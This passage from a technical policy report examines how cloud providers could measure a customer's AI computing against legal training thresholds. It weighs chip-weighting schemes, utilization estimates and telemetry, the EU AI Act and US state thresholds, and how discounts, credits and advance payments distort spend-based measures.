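A GB300 is worth only 2.5 H100s by 8-bit throughput. A customer with 400 GB300s would therefore hold 1,000 H100-equivalents by that measure and 10,000 by the index. This tenfold gap is an extreme case, and the index only estimates what the hardware could do. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300's measured throughput was about half what the index predicted.

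The effect also appears in the world's total stock of chips. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, Li found that the stock's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A threshold in H100-equivalents would have missed much of the growth in agentic capacity.

### Measured speed

Benchmarks time real work, so a provider doesn't have to decide which specification matters. MLPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, has separate tests for training and inference. A provider would divide each chip's speed on a chosen test by the H100's. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends benchmarking whole models because applications may be unable to use the hardware's highest specifications.

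For training, benchmark results give a ratio between chips close to the ratio of their peak throughputs. In Nvidia's first MLPerf training results for the B200, in November 2024, it was about 2 to 2.2 times as fast per chip as the H100, depending on the model, and the peak ratio is 2.275. For inference, the results are further from the peak ratio and less consistent. Nvidia claims that a B200 produces more than four times as many tokens as an H200 on Llama 3.3 70B when each user gets 50 tokens per second. On DeepSeek R1, it claims a 15-fold advantage for the GB200 NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips in one rack.

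The links between chips account for part of such differences. In Li's index, a GB300 in a 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, although both chips are of the same generation. A benchmark weight therefore applies to a whole system, and a provider would need a separate weight for each way it installs a chip.

The number of users also matters. Nexithon Technologies reports two MLPerf results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB300 rack. The newer rack produced about 48,900 tokens per second with 1,536 requests at once, and about 800 with five. Storage can matter nearly as much as the chip. In a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius, a server with eight B300s produced 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour after the testers added shared storage for users' caches.

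Software changes faster than hardware. Nvidia says its software improvements cut the cost of running gpt-oss 120B to a fifth in two months. If a provider updated its chip weights after such a change, a customer could enter a higher tier without renting another chip. *About InferenceX*, from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, describes another problem: companies often enter software built for the benchmark itself. SemiAnalysis responds by rerunning its tests continually. That suits a buyer who wants to know what a chip can do this month, but it would be a poor basis for a legal threshold, which customers need to be able to predict.

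### Relative price

A provider could also weight chips by their market price. If one chip costs twice as much as another, buyers presumably expect it to be about twice as useful, and the price reflects memory and networking as well as FLOP/s. In the AWS table, for example, the H200 costs about 17% more than the H100 despite having the same peak throughput.

Weighting by price undervalues new chips, however, because each generation tends to offer more computation per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the average H100 or H200 sold for about $25,600 in 2025, and it cites a range of $30,000 to $40,000 for a standalone B200. At $35,000, the middle of that range, the B200's weight is 1.37, far below its throughput weight of 2.275. An A100 at $12,000, the price in one of Epoch AI's records from 2022, would have a weight of 0.47, more than its speed justifies.

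Weights based on price also reflect the manufacturer's profit. You et al. report that Amazon's Trainium2 has about 66% of an H100's rated speed and costs Amazon around $4,000, compared with over $20,000 for an H100. Weighting by cost would therefore count a Trainium2 as at most 0.2 of an H100. Amazon designs the chip itself and so avoids most of Nvidia's profit margin, which has nothing to do with how much computing a customer gets. Rental prices would be easier for a provider to look up, but they depend on contracts and discounts.

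### The example customer under different weights

| Weighting | A100 | H100 | B200 | Customer's total (million hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10.2 |
| Purchase price | 0.47 | 1 | 1.37 | 10.5 |
| 16-bit peak throughput | 0.315 | 1 | 2.275 | 11.4 |
| TPP | 0.315 | 1 | 2.274 | 11.4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.61 | 1 | 2.39 | 11.6 |
| Measured inference speed | 0.315 | 1 | 4 | 13.3 |

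The last row uses Nvidia's Llama 3.3 claim, which compares the B200 with the H200. The H200 is at least as fast as the H100, so 4 is a cautious weight for the B200. The A100 keeps its peak-throughput weight in this row, and a different value would barely change the total.

Weighting chips by measured inference speed instead of peak throughput adds 1.9 million hours, or 16%. All of the increase comes from the B200s, whose weight rises from 2.275 to 4. The provider may not know whether the customer is training models on the B200s, in which case the higher figure is an overestimate, or serving a chatbot, in which case peak throughput undervalues them.

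The totals are fairly close together because H100s make up 87% of the customer's raw hours and have a weight of 1 in every row. If a customer rented only B200s, its total would be nearly three times as high in the inference row as in the price row. The choice of weights will matter more as customers replace their H100s.

For a rule aimed at large training runs, 16-bit peak throughput without sparsity seems the best choice. Manufacturers publish it, it agrees reasonably well with measured training speed, and it stays the same when software improves. Its main weakness is that it understates the newest chips' computing power for inference and 4-bit training.

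### What scientific computing did

Scientists who share computers faced this problem long before AI companies did. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid processes data from CERN's particle collider at about 170 sites, which buy different processors in different years. Each site promises an amount of computing, so the physicists needed a common unit. From 2009 they used HEP-SPEC06, a score taken from a commercial benchmark of general programs. They multiplied each site's processor-hours by the score of its processors, as a cloud provider would multiply accelerator-hours by a weight.

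Over the years, the benchmark became a worse guide to how fast new processors ran the physicists' own software. In April 2023 the grid adopted HEPScore23, which runs seven programs from five particle-physics experiments and takes the geometric mean of their speeds relative to a reference server. The physicists scaled the new score to equal the old one on that server, and sites could keep the old scores for machines they already had, so the change did not suddenly alter how much computing each site appeared to have.

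The US National Science Foundation's ACCESS program gives researchers credits, which they exchange for time on a particular supercomputer at a published rate. The rate may be per processor core on one machine and per GPU on another. ACCESS's predecessors, TeraGrid and XSEDE, based their conversion factors on Linpack, a benchmark that times the solution of a large system of linear equations. Linpack results depend mostly on arithmetic speed, so they have much the same bias as peak FLOP/s and favor machines that may be no faster for programs limited by memory access.

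HEPScore works well partly because physicists know which programs they will run. Cloud providers have thousands of customers with different software, so no single mix of tests would suit them all. A cloud customer near a due diligence threshold would also prefer its chips to have a low score, whereas a site on the physics grid looks better with a higher one. Letting customers supply the benchmark results would therefore be unwise.

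### Setting and revising the weights

A provider, or preferably a regulator on behalf of all providers, could publish a table with one weight for each version of each chip, along with the rating it is based on and the date. Most of the ratings are easy to find. Epoch AI's hardware database, last updated in November 2026, covers more than 180 accelerators.

Some manufacturers publish less about their chips. You and colleagues found 16-bit ratings for versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B that ranged from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. They found no published 8-bit figure for the 910C and assumed it was about double the 16-bit figure. When ratings conflict, a regulator could use the highest until someone measures the chip, since overestimating a customer's computing power would only lead to an unnecessary check.

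OpenAI's Jalapeño, an inference chip developed with Broadcom, will be harder to place on the scale. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* notes that OpenAI reported all of the benchmark results itself and emphasized efficiency, with 1.5 to 1.9 times the throughput per kilowatt of Nvidia's racks. Nvidia's GB300 was still 20 to 25% faster per chip. A weight based on efficiency would put Jalapeño above the GB300, but accelerator-hours count chips, so the weight should be based on speed per chip, which would put Jalapeño below it. A regulator would still want a 16-bit rating or an independent test before fixing the weight.

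Chips like this may also make FLOP/s a less consistent unit. *the case for more fine grained tracking of compute for ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that what counts as one operation increasingly differs between designs, because they use different number formats and basic instructions. If that continues, a regulator might need to weight unusual chips by benchmark results, even if it keeps using peak throughput for ordinary GPUs.

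The regulator should rarely change a weight after publishing it. It can add new chips without changing the old chips' weights, and the H100 can remain the unit even after the last one is retired. If 4-bit training becomes common, the regulator may have to move the whole table to that precision. The B200's weight would then double to about 4.5, because the H100 has no 4-bit mode and gains no speed below 8 bits. The regulator should make such a change at the start of a counting period and review the threshold at the same time, or customers would cross it just because the weights changed. Providers should keep the raw hours for each type of chip in the ledger so that they can recalculate old totals with the new weights.

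## Estimating operations when utilization is unknown

Several laws on large AI models set their thresholds in operations, so a provider has to convert a customer's weighted hours into FLOP to compare the customer's usage with those thresholds. An H100 running at its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s performs about 3.56 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. At that speed, the example customer's 11.4 million H100-equivalent hours would amount to 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including 3.15 × 10²⁵ from the reserved H100s.

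These estimates are ceilings, and real workloads fall well short of them. The actual number of operations is the ceiling times the average utilization, which does not appear on a bill. For the H100s, utilization determines whether the total exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for the largest models. The block would have performed 9.45 × 10²⁴ operations at 30% utilization and 1.26 × 10²⁵ at 40%, crossing the threshold at about 31.7%. The 30% assumed in *Thomson* would put the block under the threshold, and the 34% that Heim and colleagues used would put it over.

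### Four quantities called utilization

Engineers use "utilization" for several different ratios, and a provider that picks the wrong one can misestimate the number of operations by a factor of two or more.

Developers usually publish model FLOP utilization (MFU), which is the number of operations the model's mathematics requires divided by the number the chips could have performed at peak speed in the same time. Training an ordinary language model requires about six operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, uses two, and the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, uses four.

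Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chips perform, including repeated ones. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations, which take up a lot of memory. Many developers therefore discard some activations and recompute them when needed. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, the six operations become eight, and HFU is a third higher than MFU. When Google trained its PaLM model in 2022 on 6,144 TPU v4 chips, it reported an MFU of 46% and an HFU of 58%.

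The "GPU utilization" on monitoring dashboards is often a different measure, the share of time the chip was running anything at all. A chip that spends all day waiting for its memory can therefore show 100% utilization.

The last ratio is the share of purchased time that the customer spent on useful work. It excludes time when servers were idle, starting up or broken, and time spent on work that the customer lost in a crash and had to repeat. Meta reported in 2024 that effective training time was above 90% during 54 days of training Llama 3 on as many as 16,384 H100s, despite 466 interruptions. A customer that runs many short experiments would probably have a lower share.

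Suppose a customer holds one H100 for 100 hours. The chip runs jobs for 90 of those hours, 10 of which go to repeating work after a crash. While running, it performs operations at 48% of its peak, with full recomputation of activations.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time running anything | 90 hours ÷ 100 hours | 90% |
| Share of purchased time on useful work | 80 hours ÷ 100 hours | 80% |
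| HFU while running | all operations ÷ operations at peak | 48% |
| MFU while running | operations the model requires ÷ operations at peak | 36% |

Over the whole 100 hours, the chip performed 0.90 × 48% = 43% of its ceiling, or 32% without the recomputation. A provider that used the 90% from a dashboard as the utilization would estimate more than twice as many operations as the chip performed. Developers normally measure MFU while the job is running, so applying even a correct MFU to every billed hour overestimates the operations unless the provider first removes the idle time.

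### Measured values

Training runs on H100s have achieved between about a third and somewhat more than half of the 16-bit peak. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper about removing dangerous material from training data, reports an average of 558 trillion FLOP/s per H100, an MFU of 56%, with very little variation between runs. But its runs used only 128 chips, and the training took about five days. On larger clusters, chips usually spend more time exchanging data and waiting for the slowest chip.

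*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports a lower figure from a larger cluster. The software it describes trained DeepSeek-V3 at 368 trillion FLOP/s per chip on 1,024 H100s, using 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. The benchmark forced an even split of tokens among the experts. In real training, some experts receive more tokens and the others have to wait for them, so 368 trillion is probably a little high.

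That speed is 37% of the H100's 16-bit peak but only 19% of its 8-bit peak. Either percentage gives the right number of operations if the provider multiplies it by the matching peak. Multiplying the 16-bit peak by 19% would halve the estimate.

DeepSeek's own figures can be used as a check against a real training run. The company reported using 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak throughput. The model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and used 37 billion of its parameters per token. At six operations per parameter per token, pre-training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 35% of what the chips could have done in that time at their 16-bit peak.

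| Training | Chips | Precision | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | 16-bit | 46% |
| Llama 3 405B, 2024 | 8,192 to 16,384 H100 | 16-bit | 38 to 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 2,048 H800 | mostly 8-bit | about 35% |
| *Deep Ignorance*, 2025 | 128 H100 | compared with the 16-bit peak | 56% |
| *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, 2026 | 1,024 H100 | 8-bit | 37% |

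The percentages have not risen steadily. Training software has improved, but developers have also moved to larger clusters and to mixture-of-experts models, which are harder to run efficiently. Newer chips may do somewhat better. In the same benchmarks, GB200 and GB300 systems processed about three times as many tokens per second as H100s. For DeepSeek-V3, that implies roughly 1,100 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or about 45% of the 16-bit peak. None of these values comes from a 2026 frontier training run, whose developers have commercial reasons not to publish such numbers.

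Inference usually achieves less. The MLPerf result for DeepSeek R1 on eight B200s, 58,582 tokens per second, can serve as a rough guide. R1 also uses 37 billion parameters per token, and inference needs only the forward pass, so each token takes about 74 billion operations. That is 542 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 24% of the B200's 16-bit peak and 6% of its 4-bit peak. The true share is somewhat higher because the calculation leaves out the work of reading prompts. A chatbot's quiet hours can bring its average below that of a benchmark server, which has a steady supply of requests. A chip generating text for a single user may achieve less than 1% of its peak.

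Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores, combines both kinds of work, so its utilization probably falls between theirs. In a hypothetical case where the chips spend 70% of their time generating answers at 10% of peak and 30% updating the model at 40%, the average would be 19%. The actual split depends on how long the answers are and whether the developer can overlap the two stages. An AI company that has moved much of its computing from pre-training to reinforcement learning could therefore have a far lower average than the table suggests.

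### Ceiling, default and telemetry

A provider that doesn't know a customer's utilization can assume the maximum, assume a typical value or try to measure it.

Calculating the **ceiling** requires only the accelerator-hours and the rated peak of each chip. The ceiling would be 1.8 to 2.9 times the actual number of operations for the training runs in the table, and could be ten or more times the actual number for inference. Even a program that only multiplied large matrices would not reach it. *Deep Ignorance* puts the highest achievable speed of an H100 at 794.5 trillion FLOP/s, 80% of the rated peak. Using that value would lower the H100 block's ceiling to 2.53 × 10²⁵ operations, though a regulator might prefer the rated peak because it requires no testing.

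The ceiling is most useful when it is below the threshold, because the provider then needs no other information about utilization. The example customer's ceiling of 4.06 × 10²⁵ rules out 10²⁶ operations with this provider in this period if the customer used 16-bit numbers, but a customer using lower precision could exceed that ceiling. With the 8-bit peaks of the A100 and H100 and the 4-bit peak of the B200, the ceiling rises to 9.9 × 10²⁵, just below 10²⁶. To show that a customer stayed below the threshold, a provider should therefore use the peak at the fastest precision the customer might plausibly have used.

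**A fixed default.** The provider multiplies the ceiling by an assumed utilization, such as 40%. This needs no more data than calculating the ceiling does, and gives a much more realistic figure for a customer that trains models most of the time. For the training runs in the table, a 40% default would be about 14% too high for DeepSeek-V3 and 29% too low for *Deep Ignorance*. If the customer mainly runs inference or leaves many of its chips idle, the default could be several times too high.

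Separate defaults for training and inference would reduce the error, but the provider would have to know which kind of work the customer was doing. A regulator could also publish one default for everyone. Two providers would then produce the same figure from the same bill, which would make the results comparable but no more accurate.

**Telemetry.** The best readings for this purpose come from the tensor units, which perform nearly all of the operations in AI work. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) combines their activity with the clock speed of the chip's processors in a measure called Overall FLOP Utilization. The method needs no changes to the customer's software, because Nvidia's monitoring program already reports both readings. The calculation is essentially:

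utilization ≈ share of cycles in which the tensor units are active × (actual clock speed ÷ clock speed assumed in the rated peak)

If the tensor units are active in 44% of cycles and the clock runs at 91% of the assumed speed, utilization is about 40%. A chip lowers its clock speed when it gets too hot or reaches its power limit. This tends to happen when the tensor units are busiest, so the provider should multiply the two readings for each interval and then average the results. Multiplying the two averages would overestimate utilization.

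The method gives a share of the peak but does not show which precision's peak applies. If a customer trains with 8-bit numbers and the provider multiplies by the 16-bit peak, the estimate is half the correct value. The simplest solution is to ask the customer which precision it used. If the customer does not answer, the provider can use the 8-bit peak and report the result as an upper estimate. The tensor units are also active during recomputation, so the reading is closer to HFU than to MFU and can be a third higher than the figure a developer would report.

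A provider may not need readings from every chip. Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to have fairly constant utilization. If so, a random sample of servers and hours should represent the whole job well. A customer with a mixture of jobs would need a larger sample. Readings can have gaps, so the provider should also check how much of the customer's time they cover.

If the provider can't read utilization from the chips, it can estimate it from their power draw, though much less precisely. Inference limited by memory speed can draw a lot of power while performing few operations, so the same power reading could correspond to very different utilizations. But if the readings showed that the H100s were idle for a quarter of their hours, the provider could lower the block's ceiling from 3.15 × 10²⁵ operations to 2.36 × 10²⁵ without estimating how hard the chips worked the rest of the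 time.

| Estimate | What the provider needs | Result for the H100 block (FLOP) | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | hours, rated peak | 3.15 × 10²⁵ | about 2 to 3 times too high for training, more for inference |
| Default of 40% | hours, rated peak, an assumption | 1.26 × 10²⁵ | within about 30% for the training runs above; possibly several times too high for inference or idle chips |
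| Tensor activity and clock speed, with the readings above | hours, chip counters, precision | 1.26 × 10²⁵ | up to a third too high if activations are recomputed; half the true figure if 8-bit work is taken for 16-bit |
| Power | hours, meter readings, calibration for each chip | depends on calibration | large, except for finding idle time |

### Thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The company that develops the model, which the Act calls a "provider" (not to be confused with a cloud provider), must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them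 and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The EU postponed several other parts of the Act in July 2026, but the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

American rules have mostly used 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many. At 40% utilization, a customer would need about 3,250 H100s for 90 days to perform 10²⁵ operations and about 32,500 to perform 10²⁶. The higher threshold first appeared in Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which would have required cloud companies to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a model above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

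States have since adopted the same number. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes California's law, which the governor signed in September 2025. Illinois uses the same threshold as California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would also apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its sponsors were still rewriting the bill in November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

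| Rule | Threshold for one model (FLOP) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | in force, with enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | revoked |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | in force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | amended version takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | bill |

The state figures may change. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and can recommend updates, according to the National Law Review. These states also consider revenue as well as operations, and reserve their strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

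All of these thresholds apply to the training of one model, but a provider's ledger covers everything a customer did. If the example customer used its H100s at 40% utilization to train two models of equal size, each took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Neither would reach the EU's threshold, although the block as a whole exceeded it. A provider's total can also understate the training of a model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. A developer could do the original training with one provider and the rest with another a year later, and neither provider's total for a 90-day period would include the full amount. A provider can therefore use a customer's total to decide whether to ask about a model, but it needs more evidence to separate training from the customer's other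 work.

### The Commission's formula

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on estimating training compute. It allows developers to work from the hardware with the formula

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds for which the developer used them, H is their peak throughput and U is their average utilization. This is the same calculation that a cloud provider would make from its ledger. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds up the results. If it used several types of chip, H is an average weighted by the number of chips of each type. That average can mislead when the types ran for different lengths of time, as the example customer's did, so it is safer to calculate each type separately.

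One of the annex's examples is a language model that took 370,000 hours on H100s. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and a utilization of 50%, the formula gives about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The assumed 50% is higher than the utilization of most of the training runs in the table above. At 35%, the same hours would give 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

Developers can instead estimate operations from the model's size and training data. For many large language models, the European Commission accepts the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the number of training operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A cloud provider can use this as a check if the customer discloses both P and D. Suppose the example customer says it used the H100s to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, or 29% of the block's ceiling, which is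 plausible for one training run plus some idle time. If the declared model accounted for only 5% of the ceiling, the provider would have reason to ask what else the chips were used for.

The annex has separate rules for which operations to include in the formula. For a model that may pose a systemic risk, developers should generally count all computing that contributes to its capabilities, including generating synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten has to count the computing used for all 100. Developers may leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments, the training of separate reward models and the recomputation of activations. Because recomputation is excluded, MFU matches the EU's threshold better than HFU. The annex doesn't mention work that a developer has to repeat after a crash.

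The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can reach 10²⁵ FLOP in fewer chip-hours. The US export-control score, by contrast, multiplies operations by their bit length.

A developer may report an estimate if it believes the estimate is accurate within 30% of the reported figure, and it must document its method and assumptions. For a hardware-based estimate in which only the utilization is uncertain, assuming 50% utilization allows for a true value between 35% and 65%, and assuming 40% allows for 28% to 52%. No single assumption would cover everything from a busy training run to a lightly used chatbot, so a cloud provider that knows only a customer's hours can't expect to meet the same standard.

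The margin is also wide compared with the distance between many estimates and the threshold. A reported figure of either 7.7 × 10²⁴ or 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could represent a true total of just over 10²⁵. For the example customer's H100s, those figures correspond to utilizations of 24% and 44%. Most of the training values in the table fall between them, so even an estimate that met the Commission's standard might not show whether the block was above the threshold.

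### Reporting a range

A single figure for the H100 block would hide this uncertainty, so the provider could report low, central and high estimates, with the ceiling listed separately. If the provider doesn't know how the block is used, a utilization range of 20% to 60% seems reasonable. The upper end is slightly above the best training run in the table, and the lower end allows for some inference, reinforcement learning or idle time. The range is a judgment rather than a statistical confidence interval, and a customer that only runs a chatbot could easily fall below it.

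| | Utilization | H100 block (FLOP) | All of the customer's chips (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 8.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Central | 40% | 1.26 × 10²⁵ | 1.62 × 10²⁵ |
| High | 60% | 1.89 × 10²⁵ | 2.44 × 10²⁵ |
| Ceiling | 100% | 3.15 × 10²⁵ | 4.06 × 10²⁵ |

The record should also give the hours, the numerical precision assumed for the peak throughput, the source of the utilization figure and whether the total includes recomputation. Without those details, nobody could correct the estimate later or compare it with the developer's own.

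The low estimate in the last column assumes that all three types of chip had low utilization at once. That is appropriate when the provider applies one default to everything, because a default that is too high for one type may well be too high for the others. If the provider measures each type separately, the errors are more likely to partly cancel out, so the range for the total can be narrower.

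The provider can then compare the range with a threshold. If the ceiling is below the threshold, the customer's work with this provider can't have reached it, as long as the ceiling uses the right numerical precision. If the low estimate is above the threshold, a better measurement is unlikely to change the conclusion that the customer exceeded it. The H100 block's range includes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so telemetry would be worth requesting.

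Billing data may narrow the range before that. In the one-hour extract from the customer's bill, 256 of the 4,096 reserved H100s had no server running. If the same share went unused throughout the 90 days, the block's ceiling would fall to 2.95 × 10²⁵ operations, and the chips in use would need to average 33.9% utilization instead of 31.7% to reach 10²⁵.

Telemetry might still not settle whether the block's operations exceed the threshold. Suppose that readings from the tensor units average 40% over all the hours the customer held the H100s, including idle hours. The block then performed 1.26 × 10²⁵ operations. But if the customer recomputed all of its activations, only three quarters of those operations would count under the Commission's rules, and the total would fall below the threshold, to 9.45 × 10²⁴. The provider would have to ask the customer how much it recomputed. The higher figure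 is good enough for deciding whether to look more closely at the customer, but a regulator would need the details of the training run to show that a developer had failed to report a model.

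## Measuring spend when discounts, credits and equity distort it

A provider can measure a customer's spend without knowing how fast its chips are or how heavily they were used. Every provider already works out what each customer owes, the customer's finance staff have a reason to check the amount, and auditors check the provider's revenue. FOCUS, an open standard for cloud billing data, also requires the charges under *Billed Cost* to add up to the amount payable on the invoice, apart from a small allowance for rounding.

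Spend can also be measured without a table of chip weights, because a new accelerator has a price from the day a customer first rents it, even if nobody has published a reliable rating of its speed. And spend includes customers who pay by the token and have no accelerator-hours.

The same amount of money can buy very different amounts of computing. At $2 per H100-hour, $10 million buys 5 million hours, enough for at most about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At $4, it buys 2.5 million hours, enough for at most about 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP falls between these, so a provider that knew only that a customer had spent $10 million could not tell whether the customer could have reached it.

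### Four costs for the same usage

"Spend" can also mean several things on a single bill. FOCUS's *FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification* (2026) defines four costs:

- List cost is the quantity times the provider's published price, before any discount.
- Contracted cost uses the price this customer negotiated, but leaves out any further discount for committing in advance.
- Billed cost is what the invoice for the period charges. If the customer has already paid for some usage through an earlier purchase, the billed cost of that usage is zero.
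- Effective cost includes all discounts and, as FOCUS's *Effective Cost* explains, spreads advance payments over the usage they cover.

Suppose the example customer's provider lists the H100 at $7 per hour but charges this customer a negotiated rate of $6, or $3 for chips reserved in advance. The customer paid for its whole reservation before the 90 days began. It pays the list price of $14 for B200s and a spot price of $1 for A100s, and it has a promotional credit of $2 million. These prices are invented but within the range of 2026 prices.

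| $ million | List | Contracted | Effective | Billed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, reserved | 61.93 | 53.08 | 26.54 | 0 |
| B200, on demand | 15.12 | 15.12 | 15.12 | 15.12 |
| A100, spot | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Promotional credit | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Total | 75.35 | 66.50 | 39.96 | 13.42 |

The list total is 5.6 times the billed total, even though every column covers the same chips for the same hours. Finance teams check billed cost most closely, but here it leaves out the H100s, which account for most of the customer's accelerator-hours. If the customer had paid for the reservation one day later, on the first day of the period, its billed cost would have been $39.96 million.

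Effective cost removes this effect of timing. Of the four, it comes closest to what the customer paid for the computing it held, but it still depends on how good a price the customer got.

### How far prices differ

IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100 rental prices from $1.38 to $12.29 per hour in July 2026. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, charge the most. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) found that they list the same GPU at three to six times the lowest price from neoclouds, smaller companies that specialize in renting out GPUs.

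One provider can also charge different prices for the same GPU. Spheron, a GPU rental company, compared its competitors' published prices in October 2026 and found that CoreWeave charged about $6.16 per hour for an H100 on demand and $2.46 for a spot H100, which CoreWeave could take back. Part of this gap reflects a real difference in service. AIMultiple points out that spot prices leave out the cost of restarting interrupted work, so a spot customer may need more hours to finish the same job.

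At these prices, $10 million buys the following amounts:

| H100 price | Price per hour | Hours (millions) | Ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, interruptible, October 2026 | from $0.79 | 12.7 | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | 5.9 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | 4.3 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| CoreWeave, spot, October 2026 | $2.46 | 4.1 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
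| CoreWeave, on demand, October 2026 | $6.16 | 1.6 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| AWS, on demand, October 2026 | $6.88 | 1.5 | 5.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Google Cloud, on demand, July 2026 | $11.06 | 0.9 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |

The two contract prices come from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which surveys more than 100 companies that buy or sell computing. These prices are probably the most relevant to large customers. According to SemiAnalysis, buyers rent most GPUs on contracts of at least six months, at privately negotiated prices that rarely appear in public databases. AI laboratories typically sign four- or five-year contracts for tens of thousands of chips at once.

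Published discounts give some idea of how far a negotiated price can fall. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) notes that Google publicly offered about 56% off certain GPU servers to customers who committed for three years. It also cites an industry guide that describes a 6% discount as reasonable for a customer committing to spend $1 million a year with AWS. Larger customers can usually expect more, so a rule based on spend would tend to underestimate how much computing power is used by the customers it is most important to find.

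### Prices since 2024

H100 prices fell from 2024 until late 2025. AWS cut its on-demand price by 44% in June 2025, and one-year contracts reached their low of $1.70 that October. The contract price then rose by 38% in five months as demand for AI services grew faster than the supply of chips, though many observers had expected prices to keep falling as newer chips arrived. SemiAnalysis reported that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier.

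Rental prices for the newest chips rose faster. Tunguz, a technology investor, reported that one index of B200 rental prices went from $2.31 to $4.95 per hour in the six weeks after early March 2026. Prices kept rising into the autumn, when Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50.

Published prices can fail to reflect such changes for months. Sarı found that published on-demand prices for the H100, H200 and A100 stayed within a narrow range over the year to May 2026, although the entire 38% rise in H100 contract prices happened during that year. SemiAnalysis says providers often change their published prices only after contract prices have changed.

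These price movements change how much computing power a dollar threshold represents. If a regulator had set a $10 million threshold in October 2025, a customer on a one-year contract would have reached it with 5.9 million H100-hours at that month's prices, but with 4.3 million by March. The threshold would have become 28% stricter without the regulator changing it, and would loosen again if prices fell.

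A regulator could correct for market-wide price changes by dividing spend by a price index, as economists adjust wages for inflation. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes hourly indices for the H100, A100 and B200 that combine spot and contract prices. Such an index would not correct for the larger problem, which is the difference between a customer that pays $1.70 and another that pays $6.88 in the same month.

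### Credits, commitments and other items on the bill

Cloud companies give promotional credits to attract start-ups. The bill shows the usage at its normal price and a negative line that cancels some or all of the charge. These credits rarely matter for a threshold aimed at frontier AI. A start-up with $350,000 in credits could rent an H100 for 50,000 hours at $7 an hour, enough for at most 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is less than a fiftieth of the EU's threshold. A provider can also add the credits back easily, because each has its own line.

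Advance payments involve much larger sums. SemiAnalysis reports that some customers now pay more than 20% up front on contracts of four years or longer. On a five-year contract, 20% is a full year's charges, so one invoice could include four times what the customer would normally owe for 90 days. Effective cost corrects for this if the provider calculates it properly. Nebius already exports the FOCUS cost columns to its customers, but notes that its effective cost deviates from the standard.

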